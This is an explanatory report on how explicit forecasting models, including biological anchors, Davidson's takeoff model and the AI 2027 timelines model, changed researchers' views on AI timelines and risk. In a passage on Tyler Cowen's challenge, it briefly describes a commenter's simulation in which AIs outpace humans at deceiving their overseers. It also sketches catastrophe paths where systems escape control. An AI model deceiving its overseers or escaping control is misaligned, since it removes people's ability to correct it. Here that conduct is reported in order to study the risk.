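# When explicit models of AI risk and growth changed researchers' conclusions

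## What the models are and what counts as a changed conclusion

Researchers disagree about when highly capable artificial intelligence will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, how much economic growth it will bring and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They often argue from intuition, but some, particularly since 2020, have written their reasoning down as a model, a set of equations or probability estimates that turns stated assumptions into a conclusion. A few of them say that building a model, or working through someone else's, changed what they believed.

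The people who build these models don't claim much precision for them. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that data support only some of the parameters (the numbers in the equations) and that the rest are guesses. The forecasters still use a model because they find it hard to combine so many considerations without a quantitative framework, and because explicit equations let others see where a forecast comes from.

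### Three families of model

One family of models forecasts timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a specified level of ability. People usually quote its median, the date by which they think AI is 50% likely to have reached that level. The level may be AGI, which can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals, or transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

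Many of these forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the method. The modeller estimates how much compute AGI would need and how fast the supply is growing, then gets a date by something close to dividing the first by the second. The numbers are huge (GPT-3, in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP), so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They also multiply training compute by the gains from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, and call the result effective compute.

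Small differences in how fast effective compute grows can shift an AGI forecast by years. According to figures from the research group Epoch, training compute was recently growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute, which combines the two, was growing roughly 10.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that two prominent earlier forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023, had assumed only 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute. If AGI required six orders of magnitude more effective compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, developers would get there in just under six years at the faster rate and almost eleven at the slower one.

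Other forecasters extrapolate test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. It then reports an AI's "time horizon", the task length at which the AI succeeds about half the time. The AI Futures Project extends the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding.

Timeline models often also cover takeoff, the period in which AI goes from partly automating human work to fully automating it and beyond. In his takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. He then estimates how quickly AI would go from having a large economic impact to reaching human level. AI that helps with AI research can speed up the development of its successors, so the model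 has to calculate the growth rate as it runs.

Modellers have two standard ways to handle not knowing the true parameters. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they run the model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges and look at the spread of results. In a sensitivity analysis, they change each assumption and see how much the conclusion changes. The comparison between six years and eleven is a very small sensitivity analysis. Neither method helps much if the modeller holds the wrong parameter fixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency.

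A second family of models estimates the risk of catastrophe step by step. The modeller lists what would have to happen (say, that people build dangerous systems, that these systems escape control, and that nobody recovers control), assigns each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. With invented values of 80%, 50% and 20%, the result is 8%. Adding ten percentage points to each step doubles the result to about 16%, which is why critics of these estimates tend to dispute the individual guesses.

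A single figure for total risk doesn't show how the risk is spread over time, so modellers use a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years is about 60%.

A third family of models, from economics, weighs growth against extinction, so it needs a way to compare being richer with being alive. Economists use the term utility for the benefit people get from consumption. Relative risk aversion, written gamma, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. To someone ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much when gamma is 1, a case known as log utility, and a hundredth as much when gamma is 2.

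The risk of extinction worth accepting depends heavily on gamma, which no measurement of AI progress will settle. In a made-up example, life at today's consumption is worth 5 units of utility, extinction is worth 0, and AI offers everyone a tenfold rise in consumption along with some risk of extinction. Under log utility (a gamma of 1), the rise adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units, and the break-even risk is 32%. With a gamma of 2, the same rise adds only 0.9 units and the break-even risk falls to 15%. Even infinite wealth would then add just 1 unit, so no rise in consumption could justify a risk above about 17%.

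### What a surprising result can change

A model can produce an unexpected date or probability without changing what forecasters believe. Most forecasters keep an all-things-considered view, which is their final belief after adjusting the output for what the model leaves out. In April 2025, two versions of a timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Eli Lifland, who had helped build the model, put his own median at 2030, partly because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model's reasoning was confused.

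Journalists have mixed these quantities up. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's earlier modal year, the single most likely one, with the output of a newer model run on median parameters. They also mistook a website's default display, which used Lifland's numbers, for the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. The articles therefore implied a change of mind of a size that nobody had reported.

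The most important outcome in this report is a changed belief, meaning that a person's all-things-considered view moved. Surprise at a model's result is weaker evidence of this, because a surprised person may blame the assumptions or may have had no firm view beforehand. For example, the economist Charles Jones has expressed surprise at a result of his own model of growth and extinction, but that alone doesn't show that his view changed.

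A model can also change a researcher's view of which question matters most without changing their probability. Someone who had been arguing about the brain's computing power might find that it barely affects the forecast and turn to algorithmic progress instead. Such changes are easy to miss because the headline number stays the same. The AI Futures Project counts this help in ranking arguments among the benefits of modelling.

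### Four questions for each case

To decide whether a model changed somebody's mind, and whether the change was a good one, it helps to ask:

- Was the earlier belief on record?
- Did the person say that it changed?
- Does the credit belong to the model, or to the news of the time?
- Did later evidence support the new belief?

A well-documented change in a researcher's conclusions can come from a new measurement rather than an explicit model of AI risk or growth. On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a median forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, against about five for the previous leader. The new estimate was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it led Cotra (2026) to write, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,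 that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

It is often harder to tell how much a model contributed to a changed conclusion. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing from benchmarks. He added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". If he was right, the news had already inclined him toward a later date before the model gave him a reason to adopt one. Few forecasters are this open about their influences, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of a change was due to a model.

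Later evidence is also hard to use, because AGI has not arrived and forecasters can only check predictions about progress towards it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, then raised the figure to about 75% when data up to July came in.

In November, the evidence shifted in the other direction. METR estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They now expect an AI that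 can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

That evidence deserves weight, but outsiders can't inspect most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He argues that faster AI research doesn't show that automated researchers would soon produce systems better than experts at everything, which is the step that people with long timelines usually dispute.

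Later evidence can also mislead us about a model's quality. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected progress to be slower. After a period like that, any model that moved its builder towards earlier dates will look good, even if its reasoning was poor. It is a better sign if the parameter or mechanism behind the revision also turned out to be right.

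### Dividing a revision between model and data

Economic forecasters have long had to work out what caused a forecast to change. In *Algorithms for Explaining Forecast Revisions*, Richard Todd (1990) argued that people study revisions to judge the forecasts and the procedures behind them, and that a forecasting model's revision can be written as a sum of parts, each tied to particular new information. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Forecast Decomposition* software does this routinely. It takes an old and a new model with old and new data, and splits the change in the forecast into revisions of past data, news since the old forecast, and re-estimated parameters.

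The same approach works for AI timelines. Run the old model and the new model on both the old data and the new data, and compare the four results. In this invented example the published forecast moves from 2027 to 2032:

| | Old data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 2027 | 2028 |
| New model | 2031 | 2032 |

The new model adds four years to the forecast and the new data add one, whichever change is made first. Someone who saw only the first and last forecasts could have attributed the whole five-year revision to a slow year for AI.

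In real cases, the split between data and model usually depends on which change is made first. If the new model gave 2034 on the new data, the data would account for one year under the old model and three under the new one. The honest course is to report both splits, or to report their average and label it as an average. Here the average would attribute two years to the data and five to the model.

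Deciding whether a model changed a conclusion also requires deciding what counts as data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", roughly the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid 2028. Most of the listed reasons were new measurements. But he also cut his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That estimate is an input to the model, but he revised it in response to an event, so its effect on his forecast should be credited to new data rather than to the model.

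Published work seldom fills in all four boxes of the table. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's takeoff model and got AGI in 2030, where Astral Codex Ten gives the original median as 2043. Those two results fill the old model's row, but the new model's row is still empty. The AI Futures Project came closer in December 2025, when it said its forecast had moved three to five years later mainly because of better modelling. Even a full table would show only how much of the change in output came from the model and how much from the data. Explaining a change in the forecaster's belief also requires what the forecaster wrote at the time.

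### Why the record is skewed

Published cases probably overstate how often modelling changes researchers' minds, because a researcher whose model overturns her view has more to write about than one whose model confirms it. Nobody can work out the true rate from only the cases where minds changed. Publishing on a schedule helps because it also records the updates that change little. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project said it tentatively planned to update every quarter.

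Memory is also a problem. The AI Futures Project's history of its two main forecasters is unusually careful, with dated statements for most entries, but it still has gaps. Lifland's AGI median was 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. He writes that he forgets exactly why he updated, though faster progress than expected was probably part of it. He also forgets why he then moved to 2035. Kokotajlo's figure of 2070 for 2018 was reconstructed from a 30% chance he had given for 2040.

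In the experiments reported in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, participants split money with strangers five times and later took a surprise memory test that paid them for recalling accurately what they had given. They tended to recall giving more than they had, chiefly when they had given less than they themselves thought fair. This is at best indirect evidence about how AI forecasters remember their past views. But forecasters also have a self-image to protect, which could lead them to remember having been nearly right all along, or to remember a more dramatic change of mind than the one that took place.

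## Three views of what modelling does to beliefs

People who build and read models of AI risk and growth disagree about what modelling does to beliefs. Some think it disciplines thought, because writing an argument down exposes its gaps. Others suspect that forecasters start with an answer that feels right and then choose parameters to fit it. A third view is that simple models change people's minds too much. The last two views are compatible, since the second is about the people who build models and the third is mostly about those who read them.

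### Models as a discipline

One reason to build models is that unaided judgement about AI is erratic. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording seems to account for much of the 69-year gap. An explicit model can also be badly wrong, but its builder has to state how the two milestones are related.

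The forecasters also guess that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone. They point to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 reasoned from the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates look better than what most people would probably have said at the time. This is weak evidence, since the comparison is a guess and successful forecasters are easier to remember.

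An error in the group's own work makes a better case. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This ignores diminishing returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next doubling of software efficiency takes a year of research at today's pace, and that each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. At twice the pace, the first three doublings take 0.5, 0.75 and about 1.1 years, so the third takes longer than the first would have taken without the speedup. Under the old assumption, each would have taken six months.

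In December 2025, the forecasters wrote, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it." The correction and other changes to how the model treats early AI help with research, including a bug fix, together moved their date for a superhuman coder back by about two years. Nobody could have found that mistake in a hunch. Kokotajlo still felt that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions".

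Sceptics of AI risk have asked for models too. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans, and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted a formal version that took into account that people will, at least early on, keep and recommend the AIs that please them, and that they can give AIs incentives, as employers do with workers they can't fully supervise. He thought the paper barely dealt with either point, and asked "why not build such models?" The question is fair, because readers can't tell from the verbal argument whether those additions would lower the 80% to 75% or to 5%.

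Cowen broadened the complaint on the podcast EconTalk. In remarks quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he said that people worried about Covid or climate change had models that others could inspect and test against data. On AI and existential risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done". That was an overstatement, and a commenter pointed to Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps to catastrophe. But Cowen was asking for more than this, and in a passage quoted in *Where's the foom?* he looked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort". Another commenter built a small simulation in which AI alignment improves until AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it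 was cool but not actual evidence.

Cowen also had a political reason to put the burden of proof on people worried about AI risk. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that they are too willing to give the state more power in response to an uncertain danger. His standard is still useful. It implies that equations constrain thinking only when outsiders can check them against data. The AI Futures Project only partly meets that standard because many of its parameters are guesses.

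Some people replied that there was nothing yet to model, and one commenter called any mathematics at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". In a LessWrong discussion of Cowen's challenge, another commenter imagined trying to predict that the descendants of chimpanzees would kill off ground sloths. With no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, the forecaster would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons. This objection is hard to answer for models of catastrophe, but it is weaker against timeline models, which can at least draw on measured trends in compute and test results.

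### Intuition first, parameters second

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks that the popular models that forecast AI from biological comparisons can't constrain anyone's beliefs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he stages a partly invented argument with forecasters from several decades. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain's computing power at about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and strong AI to follow at around the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow as he had predicted.

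Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on available computing power, knowledge of how to build minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for available computing power, and analysing it carefully doesn't make up for not knowing the other two. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

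A modeller can answer that even large errors change the predicted date little when growth is exponential. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky gives Moravec this defence in the dialogue but rejects it because he thinks the estimate measures the wrong quantity. He argues that AI will use computation differently from a brain, just as it uses energy differently, and that nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw the brain's 20 watts.

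Yudkowsky cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. The writer Vernor Vinge said "within thirty years" in 1993, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suggests that when the evidence can't determine a date, thirty years is the figure that sounds reasonable, and "tunable underdetermined parameters" let modellers arrive at it. Commenting on a later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he made much the same charge about Kokotajlo's reuse of Cotra's framework.

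Fitting the thirty-year pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a forecast is bad. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of 2029 fits Platt's rule and is also one of the old forecasts that now look best. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years, so its forecasts aren't always thirty years ahead. That reply is weaker than it looks, because parameters chosen in 2020 to produce 2050 would also give roughly 2050 if run from 2010, provided the trends were smooth.

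Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had a similar suspicion in 2023 but more sympathy for the modellers. The debate over Cotra's report had made him suspect that AI timelines follow prevailing opinion, or "vibes". He thought this could happen unintentionally, when a modeller with many parameters gets a result that seems insane and keeps revising estimates until the result seems sane.

Suppose most people expect AGI in the 2040s and a model's first run gives 2090. The modeller looks for mistakes, finds a real one and gets 2065. The modeller looks again, finds another real mistake, gets 2048 and stops. Both corrections were right, but honest work can end up agreeing with the majority in this way because nobody looked for mistakes that had made the date too early.

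Alexander's example was Davidson's takeoff model, which had sixteen main parameters and fifty others. It gave a date of 2043, close to the prevailing guess of the 2030s or early 2040s. Alexander acknowledged that it might simply be a great model.

The AI Futures Project's model left out diminishing returns, and this error fits the account fairly well. It pushed the date earlier, towards what Kokotajlo already expected, so he had little reason to look for it. But Lifland expected a later date than the model gave, and he didn't find the error at the time either. And when the group corrected the model, Kokotajlo revised his forecast against his intuition, which shouldn't happen if researchers always follow their intuition.

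### What a surprising result proves

Alexander made an exception for takeoff speed. Davidson's model implied that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them. Alexander was less cynical about this result because nobody had "pre-existing vibes" on the subject, and because it sounded crazy, which he took as a sign that Davidson hadn't rigged it.

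The premise is doubtful, because people already had opinions about the general shape of takeoff, even if there may have been no popular figure for how many years it would last. In the same post, Alexander describes a long dispute between people at Open Philanthropy, who expected AI to rise gradually, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected it to rise suddenly. Alexander says Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was trying to flesh out its side.

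Even if the premise holds, a surprising result is evidence that a model wasn't tuned, not that it is correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, half are tuned to match opinion, and 5 of the tuned models and 25 of the untuned ones give surprising results. Untuned models then produce 25 of the 30 surprising results, which supports Alexander's inference. But bugs and bad inputs also produce surprises. If they account for 15 of those 25, and the 5 tuned models are also wrong, only 10 of the 30 surprising results are correct. Modellers who want a striking answer may also stop checking when the result sounds crazy enough.

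Trying other parameters is a more direct check. When Alexander did this with the online version of Davidson's model, the date of AGI changed easily, but most changes still produced some kind of intelligence explosion. A modeller can't have produced a result by adjusting numbers that barely affect it. But the modeller also chose the equations, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research makes an explosion much easier to get.

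### Moved too far

Critics who worry about overreaction assume that models persuade people. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected above all to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and basing life decisions on them. The blogger, a computational physicist, wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification, or to have passed tests against existing data, before anyone acted on it. titotal did not object to simplicity; the critique puts the model at only about 300 lines of code and adds that this is "not necessarily a bad thing".

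Publishing a forecast's code is of limited help to readers, because most never open it and those who do can miss problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response to titotal, describes its author's earlier look at the same simulation. The author distrusted the assumption of superexponential growth, in which each doubling of AI's time horizon comes faster than the last, and set its probability to about zero. But the author missed how odd the growth curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found.

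Caveats may not stop readers from trusting a model too much. Yudkowsky thought that giving readers a long, careful report full of alternative calculations was "probably going to cause them to give more authority to the whole thing". Some objections to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper on growth and existential risk are also about how much readers concluded from a simple model.

In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, two people disagreed about how much a weak model should change someone's beliefs when nothing better is available. One held that people with barely formed opinions can reasonably make a large update on an error-prone argument, as long as it has some connection to reality. The other answered that crude arguments exist for almost any date, so meeting one is little evidence for the date it supports. A model can be improbable even if it is the clearest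 hypothesis available.

How far a model should move a reader's estimate depends on how much she trusts it. Suppose she gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and then reads about a model that gives it 50%. If she thinks the model has a 20% chance of being broadly right, and would otherwise stay at 10%, she should move to 18%. With 60% trust she should move to 34%. She should adopt the model's 50% only if she trusts it completely. The commenter who defended large updates put a "medium" probability on Cotra's framework being a good one, so much of the disagreement was about how much trust it deserved.

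The *AI 2027* modellers defended their model as the least bad one available. That is a good reason to consult it first, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be right. People who ignore it still have to rely on something, usually a vaguer guess. In 2026, Alexander looked back at Cotra's report and decided to treat such forecasts as "small updates" that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

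### Evidence that would separate the views

The first point of disagreement is whether the belief or the model came first. The best evidence that modelling disciplines beliefs is a dated belief, then a model that contradicts it, then a change of mind. Evidence that modellers tune their models to fit their beliefs would be a record of discarded runs in which the corrections stop as soon as the output matches what the modeller already thought. Forecasters rarely publish their discarded runs, but a modeller could address the suspicion of tuning by publishing the parameters before running the model and logging every later change.

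People also disagree about whether a model's structure or a single guessed number produced the conclusion. One can test this by keeping the equations and putting in the values that critics defend. If the conclusion holds, it depends on the structure, and the debate should move to the equations. If changing one number reverses it, the reader has really changed her mind about that number and should look at the evidence for it. Cotra's report partly supports both views. Alexander concluded that its structure held up well, but that one badly misjudged parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, was enough to make its predicted date wrong.

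New data can also help distinguish the three views. If modelling disciplines thought, a revised conclusion should mostly survive when someone updates the inputs. If forecasters tune their models to fit their opinions, outputs should follow changes in opinion even when no measurement has changed. If researchers overreact to models, they should make large revisions and soon reverse them. The evidence for overreaction would be most convincing where researchers reversed a revision because of a flaw that critics had already pointed out.

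Finally, a model may change stated beliefs without changing what anyone does. Yudkowsky believes that, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy based its funding on timelines of thirty years or more and low estimates of the chance of ruin. A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that the organisation's views around 2020 were roughly thirty years and a 10% chance. But the commenter thought those figures made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to prepare for cases where timelines are short and risk is high, since their work can have more effect there.

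Another commenter cited a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that his belief in a better than 10% chance of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly the organisation prioritised AI risk. Cotra's report came out four years later, so it can't have caused that decision. To show that a model changed a funder's behaviour, one would need a grant decision that would have gone the other way without the model. For the life decisions that worry titotal, the equivalent would be people who changed jobs or plans and named the model as their reason at the time.

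## Biological anchors: did model or intuition come first?

Ajeya Cotra built her forecasting model at Open Philanthropy between about May 2019 and July 2020, and posted a draft that September. People call it "biological anchors" because it uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Cotra says her own median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 after she worked with the model. Kokotajlo changed the parameters in her spreadsheet, got a median near 2030, and says this shifted his intuitions. Yudkowsky suspects that the intuitions came before the parameters.

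### From brains to dates

Cotra explained the model in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. She defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles about every two and a half years rather than every 25. Her model forecasts when somebody could afford to train a single AI system that would have this effect once people had copied it widely. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if a collection of specialised systems did the job first, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable training data.

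Cotra's calculation starts with her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a synapse does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time it fires, about once a second. Over the whole brain, that comes to roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative system needn't do everything a person can, then multiplied by about 100 because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Her median estimate was therefore that such a system would run at 10^16 operations a second.

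Cotra thought that earlier forecasters such as Kurzweil, who mostly stopped at this point, had left out the cost of finding the right program to run on such a computer, which today means training. She estimated that cost in six ways, with these medians:

| Comparison | What training has to match | FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 10^28 |
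| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium-horizon network | The brain-sized network, with feedback after longer tasks | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after very long tasks | 10^38 |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

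The horizon is how long an AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. An AI that predicts text gets feedback after every word. One that plays the video game StarCraft may wait ten minutes for the game to end, and one that learns college mathematics may work for an hour before it can check an answer. Each such stretch counts as one data point, so a data point takes more compute when the horizon is longer. With rounded numbers from the model, a system that runs at 10^16 operations a second and needs 22 trillion data points of 32 seconds each takes about 7 × 10^30 FLOP to train, which is close to the short-horizon figure in the table.

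Cotra then took a weighted average of the six, and called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave little weight to the lifetime and genome comparisons, because nobody was training AI in ways that resembled them. She also gave less weight to possibilities in which transformative AI was already cheap, because somebody would probably have built it if it cost only a million dollars. Using equal weights barely changed the median. But when Filan questioned her, she agreed that it did change the chances of transformative AI in the next five or ten years a good deal, and Open Philanthropy cared most about those years.

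The rest of the model covers change over time. Better algorithms halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a total saving of two to five orders of magnitude. Chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the rising supply of computation meets the falling requirement. Because the requirement is a probability distribution about 22 orders of magnitude wide, the model gives a probability for each year rather than one date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts the median at 2050.

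In a simplified version, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the 10^35 that an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten gives as Cotra's median requirement. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or about 0.56 orders of magnitude, the gap closes in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, the gap closes in about 12 years, in 2032. The full model gives later dates, partly because its algorithmic gains eventually run out.

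### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Cotra's 2020 view is hard to use as evidence of whether the model or her intuition came first. She later wrote that the model's results roughly matched her all-things-considered view at the time, although that view varied with the day and with how someone asked the question. The two would match whether she adopted the model's answer or adjusted the model until its answer felt right. Her 2022 revision is more useful because both the old and new numbers are in writing. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040.

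She gave seven reasons for the move, roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would help build the ones that automate everything else. For example, if researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist at their current speed, AI tools that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

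Her second reason was that the first transformative systems might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had expected long training horizons mainly because she thought the systems would need that efficiency, so this made the rows of the table that needed less training compute more plausible. Third, she added a case in which developers simply scale up a text-predicting AI like GPT-3 to about the size of a brain. Fourth, she thought a better model would link the pace of research to investment in it, rather than extend past trends. Davidson was modeling that link in what became his takeoff model.

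The remaining, simpler reasons were that deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years and that AI had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters expected. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that difference in a little under two years.

None of the seven reasons was a surprising output of the model. Four were about what the model should contain, and Cotra credited conversations with Carl Shulman and others for three of those. One corrected an input, and two were news about AI. A generous count would credit the model with five, but it mostly served to quantify arguments that came from elsewhere. It could convert "the bar is lower" into fewer operations, and fewer operations into years. Even so, she offered the new dates as rough personal probabilities, not as the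 output of a fresh run.

Cotra also had some reasons for moving later, one of which came directly from the model. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla showed that developers had been training networks on too little data for their size. Her model sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so training it on more data meant more computation and a later date. Some readers thought the result pointed to an earlier date, because it let developers get better performance for the same money, and they could still use the old method if they preferred. Both inferences are valid given their premises, since the cost goes up if size is fixed and down if performance is fixed. But preferring Cotra's inference requires a lot of confidence in the comparison with the brain.

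The model's influence also shows in the shape of Cotra's new forecast. She gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers pointed out that her probability rose by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s and then by only one. Cotra replied that companies were raising their spending on AI quickly and couldn't keep that up beyond the 2040s or so. If spending growth slowed before transformative AI arrived, she argued, each later year would add less probability. She agreed that this was a rough argument. One reader thought uncertainty about when the growth would slow should have made the drop more gradual.

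She acknowledged influences unrelated to the model. A large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change it too little. Other influences favored shorter timelines. Most of her friends had them, and they made her own career choices look better. She had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought most of the world would call them too short.

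Since then Cotra has mostly forecast other milestones, so her recent forecasts can't be compared exactly with 2050 and 2040. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in February, she said that AI would probably beat the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. By March, she thought full automation of AI research was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out its happening soon.

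Most recently, in November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's finding about Anthropic was the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She used a small model to interpret it. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if AI doubles overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at an increase in labour of about ten times.

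She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" is superintelligence within a year. This isn't a median estimate, but it is far from 2040 and doesn't use biology.

### Kokotajlo's spreadsheet

Kokotajlo admired Cotra's framework more than her numbers. He once called her report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on it. He said that even someone who thought data was the real obstacle could use the framework by entering a higher compute requirement. He himself thought Cotra had set the requirement much too high, and worried that it might fall faster than she projected.

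In December 2025, someone asked Yudkowsky whether he saw any value in Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, given that it built on Cotra's. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't imagine anything sound being based on her work. Kokotajlo then said that, as far as he remembered, he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to the value he thought more correct, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, "why not admit that the intuition comes first"?

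Kokotajlo didn't think intuition had come first. He said that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though this was "hard to attribute exactly". He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, and said intuition still had a central role in his own work.

Yudkowsky is right that the framework alone doesn't favour either date. But "equally well" is too strong, because each date commits the forecaster to claims that evidence can count against. Unlike a hunch about 2030, a 2030 forecast in the simplified case requires believing either that transformative AI needs only about 10^28.6 FLOP, if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or that it needs about 10^33.3 FLOP, if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

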